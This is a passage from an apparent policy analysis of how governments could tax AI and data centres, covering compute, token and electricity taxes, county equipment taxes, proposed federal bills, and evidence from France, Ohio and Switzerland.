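| Rented computing | Cloud company | Partly, from its records of what customers run |
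| Calculations | AI developer or data centre operator | Yes, if their own logs are accurate |

Chips and power lines are easier to find than tokens, but it is hard to tell from them what the computing is for. The same GPU can answer a law firm's questions in the morning and train a model at night. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) asks how a law would distinguish a GPU training a language model from one rendering a video game.

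The US government also lacks complete figures on how much power data centres use. In April 2026 the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, announced its first mandatory survey of data centres, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

### Counting calculations

No government appears to tax calculations, but AI developers already estimate how many they use in training. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on developers whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train.

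Suppose a government charged 10 cents per 10^18 calculations (a billion billion). A training run at the EU threshold would owe $1 million. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion calculations for each token it reads or writes, so the 14,000-token contract review in the previous section would owe about 0.03 cents. The developer would pay as much tax on that one training run, which a token tax would not cover, as on 3.6 billion contract reviews.

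A fixed tax per calculation would have some of the faults of a fixed charge per token. New chips perform more calculations per dollar, so the tax would be a larger share of the price each year. Developers can also use shorter, less precise numbers, which make each calculation easier, so the law would need different rates for different kinds of calculation. To avoid relying on developers' logs, officials could estimate the number of calculations by multiplying each chip's top speed by its hours of use. But chips rarely run at top speed, so companies would owe tax on calculations they never made.

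### What governments already charge

Some American counties tax servers as business property. Loudoun County in Virginia, near Washington, claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world. It taxes their equipment at $4.15 a year per $100 of assessed value and will keep that rate through 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that the county expects $1.3 billion from data centres this year, including the tax on land and buildings. Data centres provide 38% of its general fund revenue, according to county figures in Columbia Gorge News. Loudoun has used some of the money to cut its tax rate on homes by 30% since 2016.

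Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) explains how the neighbouring county runs the same kind of tax. Each year, businesses list their equipment with its original cost and year of purchase. The county values a computer bought the year before at 50% of its cost, and one that is five or more years old at 5%. At the new rate of $4.50 per $100 of assessed value, the tax on a $400,000 AI server is $9,000 in the first year and $900 a year once the server is five years old. In 2025, data centres paid $241 million on equipment that cost $21.1 billion, or about 1.1% of the purchase price.

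Prince William County taxes all business computers at the same rate, so it does not need to define AI, which avoids Albrecht's problem of separating one kind of computing from another. A server storing bank records is taxed as much as an equally expensive one running a chatbot. Data centres still pay 99% of the total, and all other businesses together paid only $3.3 million in 2025.

The county raised its rate from $1.25 in 2019 to $4.15 in 2025. Over the same period, the assessed value of the computers in its data centres more than tripled. The increase did not drive the industry away, though the county might have attracted more data centres with a lower rate, since demand for them was growing quickly everywhere.

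A bigger problem for these counties is that revenue falls as servers age, so they have to keep approving new data centres. Many Loudoun residents object to the data centres' noise and their use of power and water. One retired teacher told Marketplace, in *“Data Center Alley” in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. The county has set up a reserve fund, financed mostly by data centre taxes, to cushion a fall in revenue.

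Chicago taxes rented computing through its tax on leased property, which has covered computer time since 1974 and now applies to cloud services. The rate on most cloud services was 5.25% in 2016 and had reached 11% by 2025, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax (7550)*. It rose to 15% in January 2026, and the law rules out another increase before 2028 (EY, 2026).

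Under the Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases*, the tax depends on the customer's location, so a Chicago firm pays even if the server is in another state. The provider normally collects the tax and can use the billing address to determine where the customer is. A company that also has staff elsewhere can divide the bill according to where its staff work. Free use is exempt, and so is paying only to store data on a computer outside the city.

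The Illinois Policy Institute's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson's Cloud Tax*, which opposes the tax, lists ChatGPT and Amazon's cloud service among the taxed products. If a Chicago firm has $100,000 to spend on AI, about $13,000 of that goes to the city, close to the $14,200 in federal payroll tax on an employee who costs the same. Chicago therefore already taxes AI at nearly the rate that supporters of a neutral tax would want. Its 15% rate is five times the House bill's starting rate of 3% of revenue.

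Chicago's lease tax applies equally to accounting software and video calls, so it does not target automation. Companies can avoid it by buying their own servers, and the city exempts leases between companies in the same fully owned group. Chicago expected the tax to raise about $1.1 billion at the 14% rate the mayor first proposed, including revenue from leases of things like office equipment.

Some states tax similar services at lower rates. Maryland introduced a 3% tax on data and IT services in July 2025, and Texas charges sales tax on data processing.

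Taxes on chips themselves have mostly been part of trade policy. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but exempted chips imported for American data centres. The tariff mainly targeted chips passing through the United States on their way to China, so it did little to make AI more expensive for American employers.

### What governments give back

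Many states exempt data centres from sales tax. Virginia lets qualifying operators and their tenants buy computer equipment and software tax-free. In November 2026, the state legislature's auditors reported that the exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal years 2021 to 2025. They estimated that the business it attracted paid $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar the state gave up (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026).

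Compute Law Blog cites a much more favourable estimate from Virginia's economic development agency, which found that state and local governments received $1.70 for each dollar of tax relief in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The auditors left out local taxes, which are the largest part of what data centres pay in Virginia. The state bears most of the cost of the exemption, while Loudoun and Prince William counties collect most of the revenue. Any such estimate depends on how many data centres would have come to Virginia without the exemption.

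A country with VAT would also let a data centre reclaim the tax on its servers, but it would let other taxed businesses do the same. Small Virginia firms, by contrast, still pay sales tax on their computers.

Data centres also benefit from federal expensing, which is worth about $6,900 on a $400,000 server at an interest rate of 5%, compared with spreading the deductions over six tax years. According to Ramzanali, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. Some of that is tax they will pay later.

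### The 2026 proposals

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the most detailed federal plan on 6 August. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end three tax breaks for new data centres:

- the first-year write-off
- tax relief for investing in poorer areas through "opportunity zones"
- the favourable treatment of rent paid to real estate investment trusts, which generally owe no corporate tax on profits they pay out

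Wyden's plan would also tax data centre operators' revenue at a "low single-digit rate". He has not settled how to spend the money but wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's effects on the economy. His staff promised draft legislation for the autumn.

A revenue tax would miss companies that use their own data centres and bill nobody for the computing. Wyden's staff therefore propose estimating a minimum revenue for the largest ones. Suppose a company's data centre costs $2 billion a year in wear on buildings and servers and $500 million in power, rent and wages. If officials added 20% for profit, they would treat the data centre as having $3 billion in revenue. At a 3% rate, the company would owe $90 million even if it sold no computing.

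The staff suggest applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. They would exempt a company's own IT department if it is small and the company does not sell AI or cloud services. This would spare ordinary office computer rooms, but also a firm that replaced its staff with an open-weight model running on a few of its own servers. Most operators would also get a discount for equipment installed before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets by cost were that old, its tax would fall by a fifth.

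Other Democrats want to tax the electricity that data centres use. In May Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for a tax on data centres in an opinion article for TIME (Bloomberg Tax, *Elizabeth Warren Demands AI Legislation Include Tax*, 2026). Her proposed excise on their energy use would increase with their size. If AI caused major layoffs, the money could go to unemployment insurance.

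Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102 in August, which would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used that much in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Salinas would spend the money on things like affordable housing, public lands and cleaning up hazardous waste.

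Virginia already has such a tax. Since 1 July it has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, including for power they generate themselves (Techstrong.it), and the tax expires in June 2028. Legislators had fought over data centres' sales tax exemption until June, when the state Senate suggested keeping it and charging a fee on their diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The state adopted the electricity tax instead of that fee. It can keep up to $600 million a year from the tax and must refund the rest. That limit is close to the exemption's net cost of $632 million a year, as estimated by the auditors, but the exemption has grown quickly and was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025.

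The table shows these taxes and tax breaks for the $400,000 server, assuming it draws 10 kilowatts all year, including cooling, and rents for $150,000 a year.

| Tax or tax break | Rate | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Prince William County equipment tax | $4.50 per $100 of assessed value | Costs $9,000 in the first year, falling to $900 |
| Chicago lease tax, if all customers are in Chicago | 15% of rent | Costs $22,500 a year |
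| Wyden's proposal, assuming a 3% rate | 3% of revenue | Costs $4,500 a year |
| Salinas's bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Costs $880 a year |
| Virginia electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Costs $960 a year |
| Sales tax exemption, where the tax is 6% | Full price | Saves $24,000 once |
| Federal first-year write-off | Full price | Saves $6,900 once |

At these rates, the sales tax exemption would be worth 25 years of Virginia's electricity tax, several times longer than a server usually lasts.

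### Jobs and neighbours

Wyden's staff justify their tax by citing higher energy prices, drained local resources and upheaval at work. The first two are local effects of any data centre, since one that stores holiday photos uses land, water and power just as one running chatbots does. The harm to workers can happen far away, since a chatbot running in Loudoun could replace call-centre staff in Ohio. Loudoun would then collect the property tax, and the Ohio town would get none of it.

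Local costs are a good reason for local charges on power, water or noise. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* argues that tax breaks for data centres take money from schools and that the industry pushes up utility bills. Whether schools lose money depends on local tax policy. Loudoun, for example, has used data centre taxes to build schools.

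Other supporters worry about jobs. Simon Johnson, a Nobel-winning economist, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted by Albrecht). Data centres are also convenient to tax because they are hard to hide and a few very large companies own many of them.

The rates proposed so far would barely slow automation. If providers passed on the whole cost, Wyden's tax at 3% would add at most about $600 to the $20,000 of software that replaced the office worker in the earlier example, and Salinas's would add about $120. The $1.76 billion from Salinas's tax would pay for about 29,000 jobs at $60,000 each, if all of it went to jobs.

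A tax on buying hardware could raise more for now than a tax on AI revenue. Wyden's staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $700 billion on data centres this year, so a 3% tax on all of it would raise $21 billion. The same rate on $300 billion of AI revenue would raise $9 billion. But the hardware tax would stop raising money when companies stopped building, and some of the spending is abroad.

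The main objection to using a compute tax against automation is that computing is a business input. Albrecht points out that the tax would also raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", though they would accept taxing AI capital at a later stage, when AI systems consume much of what they produce. Albrecht adds that companies learn from one another's use of computing, which could justify a subsidy, but he doubts that anyone could set one well.

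The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the medical and engineering advances lost by slowing AI would outweigh the disruption avoided, and that nobody yet knows whether wages will shrink enough to need replacing as a tax base. Neither argument applies to a charge for the power lines a data centre needs.

The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* objects that data centres already pay a lot of tax and could move elsewhere. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026) builds on the Tax Foundation's model of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit. Existing taxes take 24% of the profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. A 3% revenue tax would cost $6.6 million, or another 20% of profit, leaving the Californian data centre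 with no profit.

Michel, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is right that a revenue tax is hardest on the least profitable firms. But his calculation assumes that the data centre cannot raise its prices, although every American competitor of similar size would face the same tax. Companies can also normally deduct excise taxes from taxable profit, which would reduce the net cost to about $5.2 million.

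Some critics of new taxes also oppose the existing tax breaks. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, predicts that companies will build data centres without subsidies, and he would start by "nixing all the subsidies". The AI Now Institute wants to end them too. The Tax Foundation would keep the federal write-off on grounds of neutrality. That reasoning does not support a sales tax exemption that applies only to data centres. A state could repeal such an exemption without defining AI or measuring how anyone uses a chip.

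## Does taxing possession differ from taxing use?

Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, already pay tax on both possession and use. Each year the county taxes the servers they own, and since July the state has taxed each kilowatt-hour they use. A tax on possession is due however little a machine runs, while a tax on use rises with the work it does.

Motorists pay both kinds of tax, an annual vehicle tax on possession and a fuel duty on use. Suppose vehicle tax is £200 a year, fuel duty is 50p a litre and a car burns 7 litres every 100 kilometres. Someone who drives 2,000 kilometres a year pays £200 in vehicle tax and £70 in fuel duty. Someone who drives 20,000 kilometres pays the same vehicle tax but £700 in fuel duty. Vehicle tax might persuade a household to sell its second car, but only fuel duty raises the cost of each trip.

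### One chip, two taxes

A 2% annual tax on possessing a $30,000 AI chip would cost its owner $600 a year. If the chip runs 60% of the time, or 5,256 hours a year, a tax on use of about 11.4 cents an hour would raise the same amount. That is a small part of what customers pay for computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the October price of an hour on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at $2.74 in actual rentals and $3.53 in advertised ones.

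| Share of the time the chip runs | Hours worked | Ownership tax for the year | Ownership tax per hour worked | Hourly tax for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,752 | $600 | 34 cents | $200 |
| 60% | 5,256 | $600 | 11.4 cents | $600 |
| 90% | 7,884 | $600 | 7.6 cents | $900 |

If a tax on owning a chip and a tax on using it would cost the same when the chip runs 60% of the time, a buyer who knew it would run that much would have no reason to prefer either. The choice matters because nobody knows in advance how much a chip will run, and because companies already own many chips.

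### What owners would do

An hour of work on an H100 uses about 13 cents of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a customer offers 20 cents an hour to run a low-priority job overnight, when the chip would otherwise sit idle. Under the ownership tax the company accepts, since it owes $600 either way. Under the hourly tax, electricity and tax together cost 24 cents an hour, so the company refuses the job and the government collects no tax for those hours.

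The ownership tax acts earlier, when a company decides whether to buy. If the chip lasts five years, it costs $6,000 a year, and the tax adds 10% to that. This raises the cost per hour of use from $3.42 to $3.77 for a design studio that uses its chip 20% of the time, and from 76 to 84 cents for a cloud company that keeps its chips busy 90% of the time. Renting was already cheaper for the studio, and the tax widens the gap between the two companies' hourly costs by 27 cents. An hourly tax adds 11.4 cents to both costs, so it does not change the gap.

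Pushing small owners towards shared clouds helps a government that also taxes tokens, because a firm can otherwise avoid the token tax by running an open-weight model on its own chips. It also gives the largest cloud companies more customers. Exempting small owners would undo both effects. Texas has exempted $125,000 of business equipment at each location since the start of 2026, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The studio could own four of these chips there tax-free, and a bigger firm could do the same at every branch office.

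How much of an hourly tax customers pay depends on how scarce chips are. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had already booked all capacity due to open until August or September. In a market like that, owners already charge as much as customers will pay, so they would bear most of either tax. Firms replacing staff with AI would see little change in price. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. When chips stand idle, competition pushes rents down towards running costs, which include an hourly tax, so customers start to pay it.

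In a glut, the owner of a server whose time goes unsold would still owe the ownership tax but no hourly tax, so the hourly tax shifts risk from owners to the government. Revenue from the hourly tax would fall in a slump and rise in a boom, which suits a fund for displaced workers if job losses come when firms use AI most.

A new tax on owning chips could raise money quickly and do little damage at first, because chips already in place would keep running. But companies would expect the government to impose another one and would buy fewer chips. Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing capital impractical for this reason, and because such taxes resemble expropriation.

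Taxing use instead of possession does not by itself answer the production-efficiency objection, because a tax on each hour a bank uses its chips still raises the cost of a business input. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use for this reason.

### Valuing a chip

To tax possession, officials need a list of who owns what and a value for each item. Businesses in Loudoun declare by 1 March the equipment they had in the county on 1 January, so a server that arrives on 2 January is not taxed that year. The lists depend on owners reporting honestly. Walczak writes in the Tax Foundation's *Personal Property De Minimis Exemptions Slash Compliance Burdens at Trivial Cost* that tax offices lack the resources to check them consistently, and recalls an observer who called the levy a "tax on honesty" more than 80 years ago.

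A tax office can reduce the number of owners it has to track by exempting small ones. Indiana removed about 225,000 of its 320,000 businesses from the tax rolls and lost only about 4% of the revenue. That approach would suit AI chips, most of which belong to a few very large companies, as long as the exemption threshold did not apply to each location separately.

Valuing the chips is harder, because estimates of how fast they age differ. According to Fortune, the big cloud companies write them off over five or six years, while one analyst thinks they lose their economic value in about three. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) finds that they keep working for seven to nine. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, although they still worked. Rents don't resolve the disagreement either, since, according to SemiAnalysis, rents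 for older chips recovered when most observers had expected them to fall steeply.

With a fixed table like Prince William County's, officials don't have to revalue equipment every time the market moves, but the table can go out of date. Loudoun hired consultants in 2025 to compare its table with market values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. It then raised its valuation of one-year-old data centre computers from 50% to 60% of cost and cut its valuation of four-year-old ones from 20% to 15%, according to the tax consultancy DMA.

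The next table applies real tax rules to the $30,000 chip. Henrico County (2025), also in Virginia, has one schedule for data centres with at least a megawatt of capacity and another for computers elsewhere. The last row uses the rules of France's former business tax on equipment, with a local rate of 20%.

| Where the chip is | Taxable share of cost, year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Tax over five years |
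|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun data centre | 60% | 30% | 10% | $1,990 |
| Henrico data centre | 50% | 20% | 10% | $940 |
| Henrico office | 75% | 38% | 18% | $2,130 |
| France before 2010 | 16% | 16% | 16% | $4,800 |

Henrico charges more than twice as much tax on a chip in an office as on the same chip in a large data centre, because it values the office chip higher and taxes it at a higher rate. The gap reflects the county's wish to attract data centres. France did not reduce a machine's taxable value as it aged, which made the tax easy to calculate but heavy on old equipment.

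Tables based on cost also favour companies that design their own chips, as Google does. They record what they paid to have a chip made, which can be far less than Nvidia would charge for one of similar power. The Sacramento County Assessor's *2025 Schedule of Percentages Applied to Historical Costs* (2025) uses resale prices to work out how fast office computers lose value. That is practical for machines resold in large numbers, but AI servers have a smaller second-hand market.

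### Reading a meter

A tax on use needs no valuation, but officials have to trust the count. A cloud company's bill is a fairly good measure of use, because the customer will complain if it is too high and the company will not want it too low. When a firm runs its own chips, it has no customer to check the hours.

A tax on chip-hours has to specify whether it counts hours rented or hours in use. Many customers rent chips by the year and pay for them day and night. If the tax counts rented hours, these customers owe the same amount whether their chips are busy or idle, so the tax is in effect on possession. If it counts only hours in use, officials need readings from the chips, usually through software that the taxpayer controls.

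With an hourly tax on chips, the tax per answer falls as chips get faster, because each hour produces more answers. *Position* makes a similar point about taxing calculations. If a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, the tax halves, although the text replaces just as much human work. A token tax would stay the same, though tokens are harder to audit.

Fuel duty has the same problem, because electric cars use the roads but burn no petrol. In November 2025 the British government announced a per-mile charge on electric cars from 2028. New Zealand already sells distance licences in blocks of 1,000 kilometres to owners of diesel and electric cars, and uses odometer readings to measure the distance. Drivers can tamper with odometers, but every car has one and they all measure the same thing.

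### Robots have no odometer

Robots are easier to value than chips because factories keep them longer and their prices change more slowly. A 2% tax on a $100,000 welding arm is $2,000 a year. That is $1 an hour if the arm works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and 33 cents if it works three. Owners would have a slightly stronger reason to own fewer robots and run them around the clock, and the robots might then replace night-shift workers too.

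A tax on use would avoid that, but there is no common unit of robot work. Under an hourly tax, an owner could double a welding robot's speed and halve the tax on each weld. A tax per weld would need a different rate from a tax per parcel, and parcels vary greatly in size. Some suppliers rent out robots by the hour or by the item, so tax authorities could measure use from their invoices, but firms could avoid the tax by buying robots outright. Robotaxis are an exception because their rides are recorded. For most other robots, a tax on possession is more practical.

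### What happened when governments stopped taxing equipment

Evidence on possession taxes comes mainly from governments that abolished them. France's *taxe professionnelle*, created in 1975, brought in about half of local governments' tax revenue. The law set a machine's yearly rental value at 16% of its purchase price, and nearly 35,000 municipalities taxed that value at their own rates. The rates averaged over 20%, so the owner of a typical machine paid more than 3% of its original price in tax every year. From 2010 the government stopped taxing equipment and introduced a smaller national tax on firms' value added.

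Bergeaud, Brouillette and colleagues (2026), in *The Aggregate Consequences of Local Capital Taxation*, followed about 139,000 firms from 2004 to 2015. They compared firms that relied on equipment to a similar degree but faced different local tax rates. Before the reform, these firms' equipment stocks moved together. Afterwards, firms that had faced higher rates bought more equipment than the others. By 2015 the reform had increased the average firm's equipment by about 7% and its hourly wages by about 1.3%, while total hours worked hardly changed.

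*Ten years on from the business tax reform* (Bergeaud, Jousselin and Malgouyres, 2021), an earlier study of the reform, found that hours worked rose roughly in proportion to equipment. The later paper controls more carefully for differences between firms with a lot of equipment and firms with little, so its result is probably the better guide. Neither study found that cheaper machines reduced work at the firms that bought them, which weakens the case that making machines more expensive would save jobs. The comparison between firms can't show whether competitors lost staff.

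Using a model of the whole economy, Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that the reform will eventually raise real income per worker by 8%, or by 5.1% in another version of the paper. Much of this gain comes from a tax cut of about €5 billion a year. If the government had replaced all the lost revenue with a higher tax on value added, the gain would have been only 1.3%. The model assumes that municipalities wasted the money they raised, so losing it does not harm local services.

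If chip buyers responded as French firms did, a rough calculation suggests that a $600 tax on the $30,000 chip would leave them owning 3% to 4% fewer chips after several years. On the figures Acemoglu and his co-authors use for equipment, depreciation and the investor's return come to about 18% of a machine's price each year. The French tax added more than a sixth to that cost, and removing it increased equipment by 7%. On the same basis, the chip costs its owner nearly $7,000 a year, so a $600 tax adds about 9%. The true reduction in chips could be larger, because a cloud company can build in another country more easily than a French bakery can move abroad. But even twice that reduction would be hard to notice at the current pace of construction.

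American states have long been giving up these taxes. Walczak reports that movable property, which includes machinery, provided 42% of property tax revenue in 1860 and 5% in 2021. The Tax Foundation more recently counted fourteen states that broadly exempt it.

Ohio's repeal had a very different result from France's. The state had taxed business equipment and inventory on 25% of their value, raising about $2.1 billion a year, most of it for schools. In 2006 it began to phase out the tax and replace it with one on firms' total sales. Supporters cited a forecast of 43,250 new jobs. Mughan and Propheter (2017), in *Estimating the Manufacturing Employment Impact of Eliminating the Tangible Personal Property Tax*, compared Ohio with other states that had resembled it before the repeal. They estimated that Ohio had about 19,300 fewer manufacturing jobs a year than it would have had without the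 repeal. Other versions of their model gave losses of between 13,400 and 28,400.

Mughan (2020), in *Reducing Taxes as a Path to Growth?*, attributes the job losses to machines becoming cheaper relative to workers, and adds that firms could afford to keep unproductive equipment. Supporters of a robot tax predict this effect. But the years after the repeal included the 2008 recession and a collapse in car sales, which hurt Ohio's factories badly, and it is hard to build a comparison state with as many car plants. The new tax on sales may also have reduced employment. Evidence from one state is weaker than evidence from 139,000 French firms, although it does capture jobs lost at competitors within the state, which the French comparison misses.

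Taxes on buildings seem to affect investment less. IPP, a French policy research institute, found that France's 2021 cut to its tax on business premises had no clear effect on investment. A county that wanted revenue from AI without discouraging it might do better to tax a data centre's land and buildings than the chips inside.

### What happened when governments charged for use

Switzerland switched from taxing possession of lorries to taxing their use. Until 2001 it charged a flat annual fee for each lorry. It then introduced a charge per kilometre that depends on the lorry's weight and emissions, with an on-board device to record the distance. Lorry traffic, which had been growing for years, fell by several per cent over the next two years, and hauliers made fewer empty trips. The government raised the weight limit from 28 to 34 tonnes at the same time, so some of the fall came from lorries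 being able to carry more.

AI companies could respond to an hourly tax in much the same way. A chip can process many customers' requests at once, so companies would have a reason to wait a fraction of a second longer to group more requests together. They would then pay less tax per answer while replacing just as many workers.

Britain's Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use, offers a cleaner comparison. From 2001 most firms paid the full rate, while plants in energy-intensive industries that agreed to efficiency targets paid a fifth of it. The economists Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner found that the full rate reduced factories' electricity use by more than a fifth compared with the discounted rate. They found no significant effect on employment.

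An AI company would probably respond less, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, and electricity accounts for about 13 cents of that, or 5%. The tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill would add just over a cent to the rent, or less than half a percent. Even a tax that doubled the price of electricity would add about 13 cents, which is less than the difference between EconoTimes's two measures of the market price.

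## Can one country tax AI on its own?

A tax on chips or electricity applies only to machines inside the country that charges it, but the AI that a country's firms use often runs elsewhere. Suppose a French furniture maker pays to use an American company's model, which runs on servers in Ireland. France, Ireland and the United States could each try to tax that contract.

### Who can collect what

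In the table's example, the provider uses servers worth $60,000 to serve the customer, makes a $20,000 profit on the contract and records a quarter of that profit in its Irish subsidiary. The tax on owning servers is 2% a year, and the taxes on use are 3% of the price.

| Tax | France | Ireland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership tax on the servers | Nothing | $1,200 | Nothing |
| Usage tax on the provider | $3,000, if it covers foreign sellers | $3,000, if it covers all AI run there | $3,000, if it covers exports |
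| Usage tax on the customer | $3,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tax on the provider's profit | Nothing | $750 | Up to $3,150 |
| VAT | $20,000, which the customer reclaims | Nothing | No VAT |

Three countries could tax the provider on the same sale, for a total of $9,000. VAT avoids this through the destination principle, under which only the customer's country taxes the sale. A usage tax on the customer works the same way. France would require the furniture maker to declare what it paid and add 3%, much as the company already declares VAT on foreign services.

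France collects no profit tax because its treaties generally let it tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as a sales office. According to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*, frustration with this rule led European governments to tax digital companies' revenue instead. Ireland's $750 is 15% of the profit recorded there, which the company can partly control. For example, it can move profit to the United States by having the Irish subsidiary pay its parent more for the right to use the model. A provider that makes a loss owes profit tax in neither country.

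Kenya has more freedom because it has no income tax treaty with the United States. In December 2024 it replaced its digital services tax with one that treats 10% of a foreign company's Kenyan digital sales as profit and taxes that profit at 30%. The tax is therefore 3% of sales, or $3,000 on a $100,000 contract if the tax applied to it. Colombia has a similar tax that lets foreign sellers choose between a 10% withholding tax and paying 3% of their digital income, according to PwC.

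If the customer were a bank that could not reclaim its VAT, the government would keep $20,000 in France or $16,000 in Kenya, far more than any other tax in the table would raise.

None of these taxes comes close to replacing taxes on wages. Suppose the $100,000 contract replaced French employees who cost $150,000. France would lose about $70,000 in income tax and social contributions until they found other work. It would gain $12,500 in corporate tax on the furniture maker's extra profit and $3,000 from the usage tax. The usage tax rate would have to be about 58% to make up the difference.

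### Countries without data centres

Irwin, Wu and Barez argue in *Position* that a token tax would let countries without data centres share in the revenue from AI, because it would be collected where the customer is billed. They are right about where the money would go, since Kenya could tax Kenyan use of a model run in Ireland but would get nothing from an ownership tax.

But their tax exempts business use, so Kenya would collect nothing from the firm in Nairobi and could tax only consumers. If 100,000 Kenyans each paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 10% token tax would raise $2.4 million a year. Kenya's 16% VAT on the same subscriptions would raise $3.8 million.

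Kenya would gain at the expense of foreign shareholders only if providers absorbed the tax. EconoFact explains why a company like Facebook might do so. If Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers at its most profitable price, and serving them costs almost nothing extra, a 2% tax takes $60 million but gives it no reason to change the price. An AI provider, however, pays for chips and electricity each time someone uses the model. If it sells tokens for $1 that cost 60 cents to produce, and sales fall steadily as the price rises, a 10% tax would lead it to raise the price by about 3 cents, so customers would bear roughly a third of the tax. With strong competition, they would bear nearly all of it. EconoFact concludes that there is little firm evidence on who bears existing digital taxes.

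To tax foreign AI services as a percentage of their price, Kenya's tax office would need to know which companies have Kenyan customers and how much those customers pay. It would also need a way to collect the tax from the companies. VAT registration already covers much of this, and officials could check reported sales against card and mobile-money payments. A tax based on the number of tokens would require far more information, because the token logs would belong to a cloud company in Ireland. Kenya would have to ask the Irish authorities for help or persuade an American developer to open its model to auditors.

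### Data centres that move

Taxes on servers and electricity give companies a reason to build elsewhere. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing consumption partly because it is harder to relocate. If Ireland taxed its data centres heavily, a provider might serve France from Sweden, but a French tax on customers would raise the same amount either way.

Most evidence on how easily data centres move comes from American states competing for them. Between 2008 and 2025, 38 states passed tax breaks for data centres, according to the Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* (2026). In Georgia, the state auditor (DOAA) summarised a University of Georgia study in its *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The study attributed only about 30% of data centre activity to the state's sales tax exemption, while an earlier study from 2022 had assumed 90%.

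The cost of a tax exemption for each data centre it attracts depends on how many would have come without it. Suppose 100 data centres open and each saves $10 million in tax. If 30 came because of the exemption, the state has given up $700 million from the other 70, or about $23 million for each one it gained. If 90 came because of it, the state has given up $100 million, or about $1.1 million for each one it gained.

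The Tax Foundation thinks taxes on equipment drive projects away. It estimates that a $1 billion data centre in California would pay $72.6 million in sales tax in its first year, and California was the only state in its study to tax such equipment. A large upfront bill probably affects where companies build, though they kept building data centres in Prince William County as its annual tax rate rose. Moving between US states is easier than moving abroad, so evidence from the states may overstate how many data centres would leave a country. Data centres that train models can move more easily than those that answer users, because no user is waiting for a reply during training.

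### Firms that move the work

A French company could also try to avoid the tax by having a Swiss subsidiary buy the tokens or by hiring a Moroccan call centre that uses the same model. France could tax the first arrangement based on where the staff who use the model work, but the second would appear only as a bill for customer service. Avoiding a 3% tax on a $100,000 contract would save $3,000, hardly enough to justify either arrangement. At 20%, the company would save $20,000, and one with a much larger AI bill might find the move worthwhile.

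Economists have raised the same concern about robots. Bogenschneider cites Joachim Englisch, who expects extra taxes on robots to make a country much less attractive to investors. Bogenschneider disagrees, arguing that high-tax places attract investment because a tax deduction for a machine is worth more where the tax rate is higher. He points out that businesses grow in California and London, while Caribbean tax havens attract few factories.

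If a $100,000 robot earns $130,000 over its life and the firm can deduct the whole price, the firm owes $7,500 on the $30,000 profit at a 25% tax rate and $4,500 at 15%. The deduction makes the high-tax country more attractive only if the firm claims it there and reports the income elsewhere. The firm would then save $25,000 at the 25% rate and owe $19,500 at the 15% rate, a net tax saving of $5,500. Bogenschneider says that firms shift much of this income abroad, but governments try to stop them.

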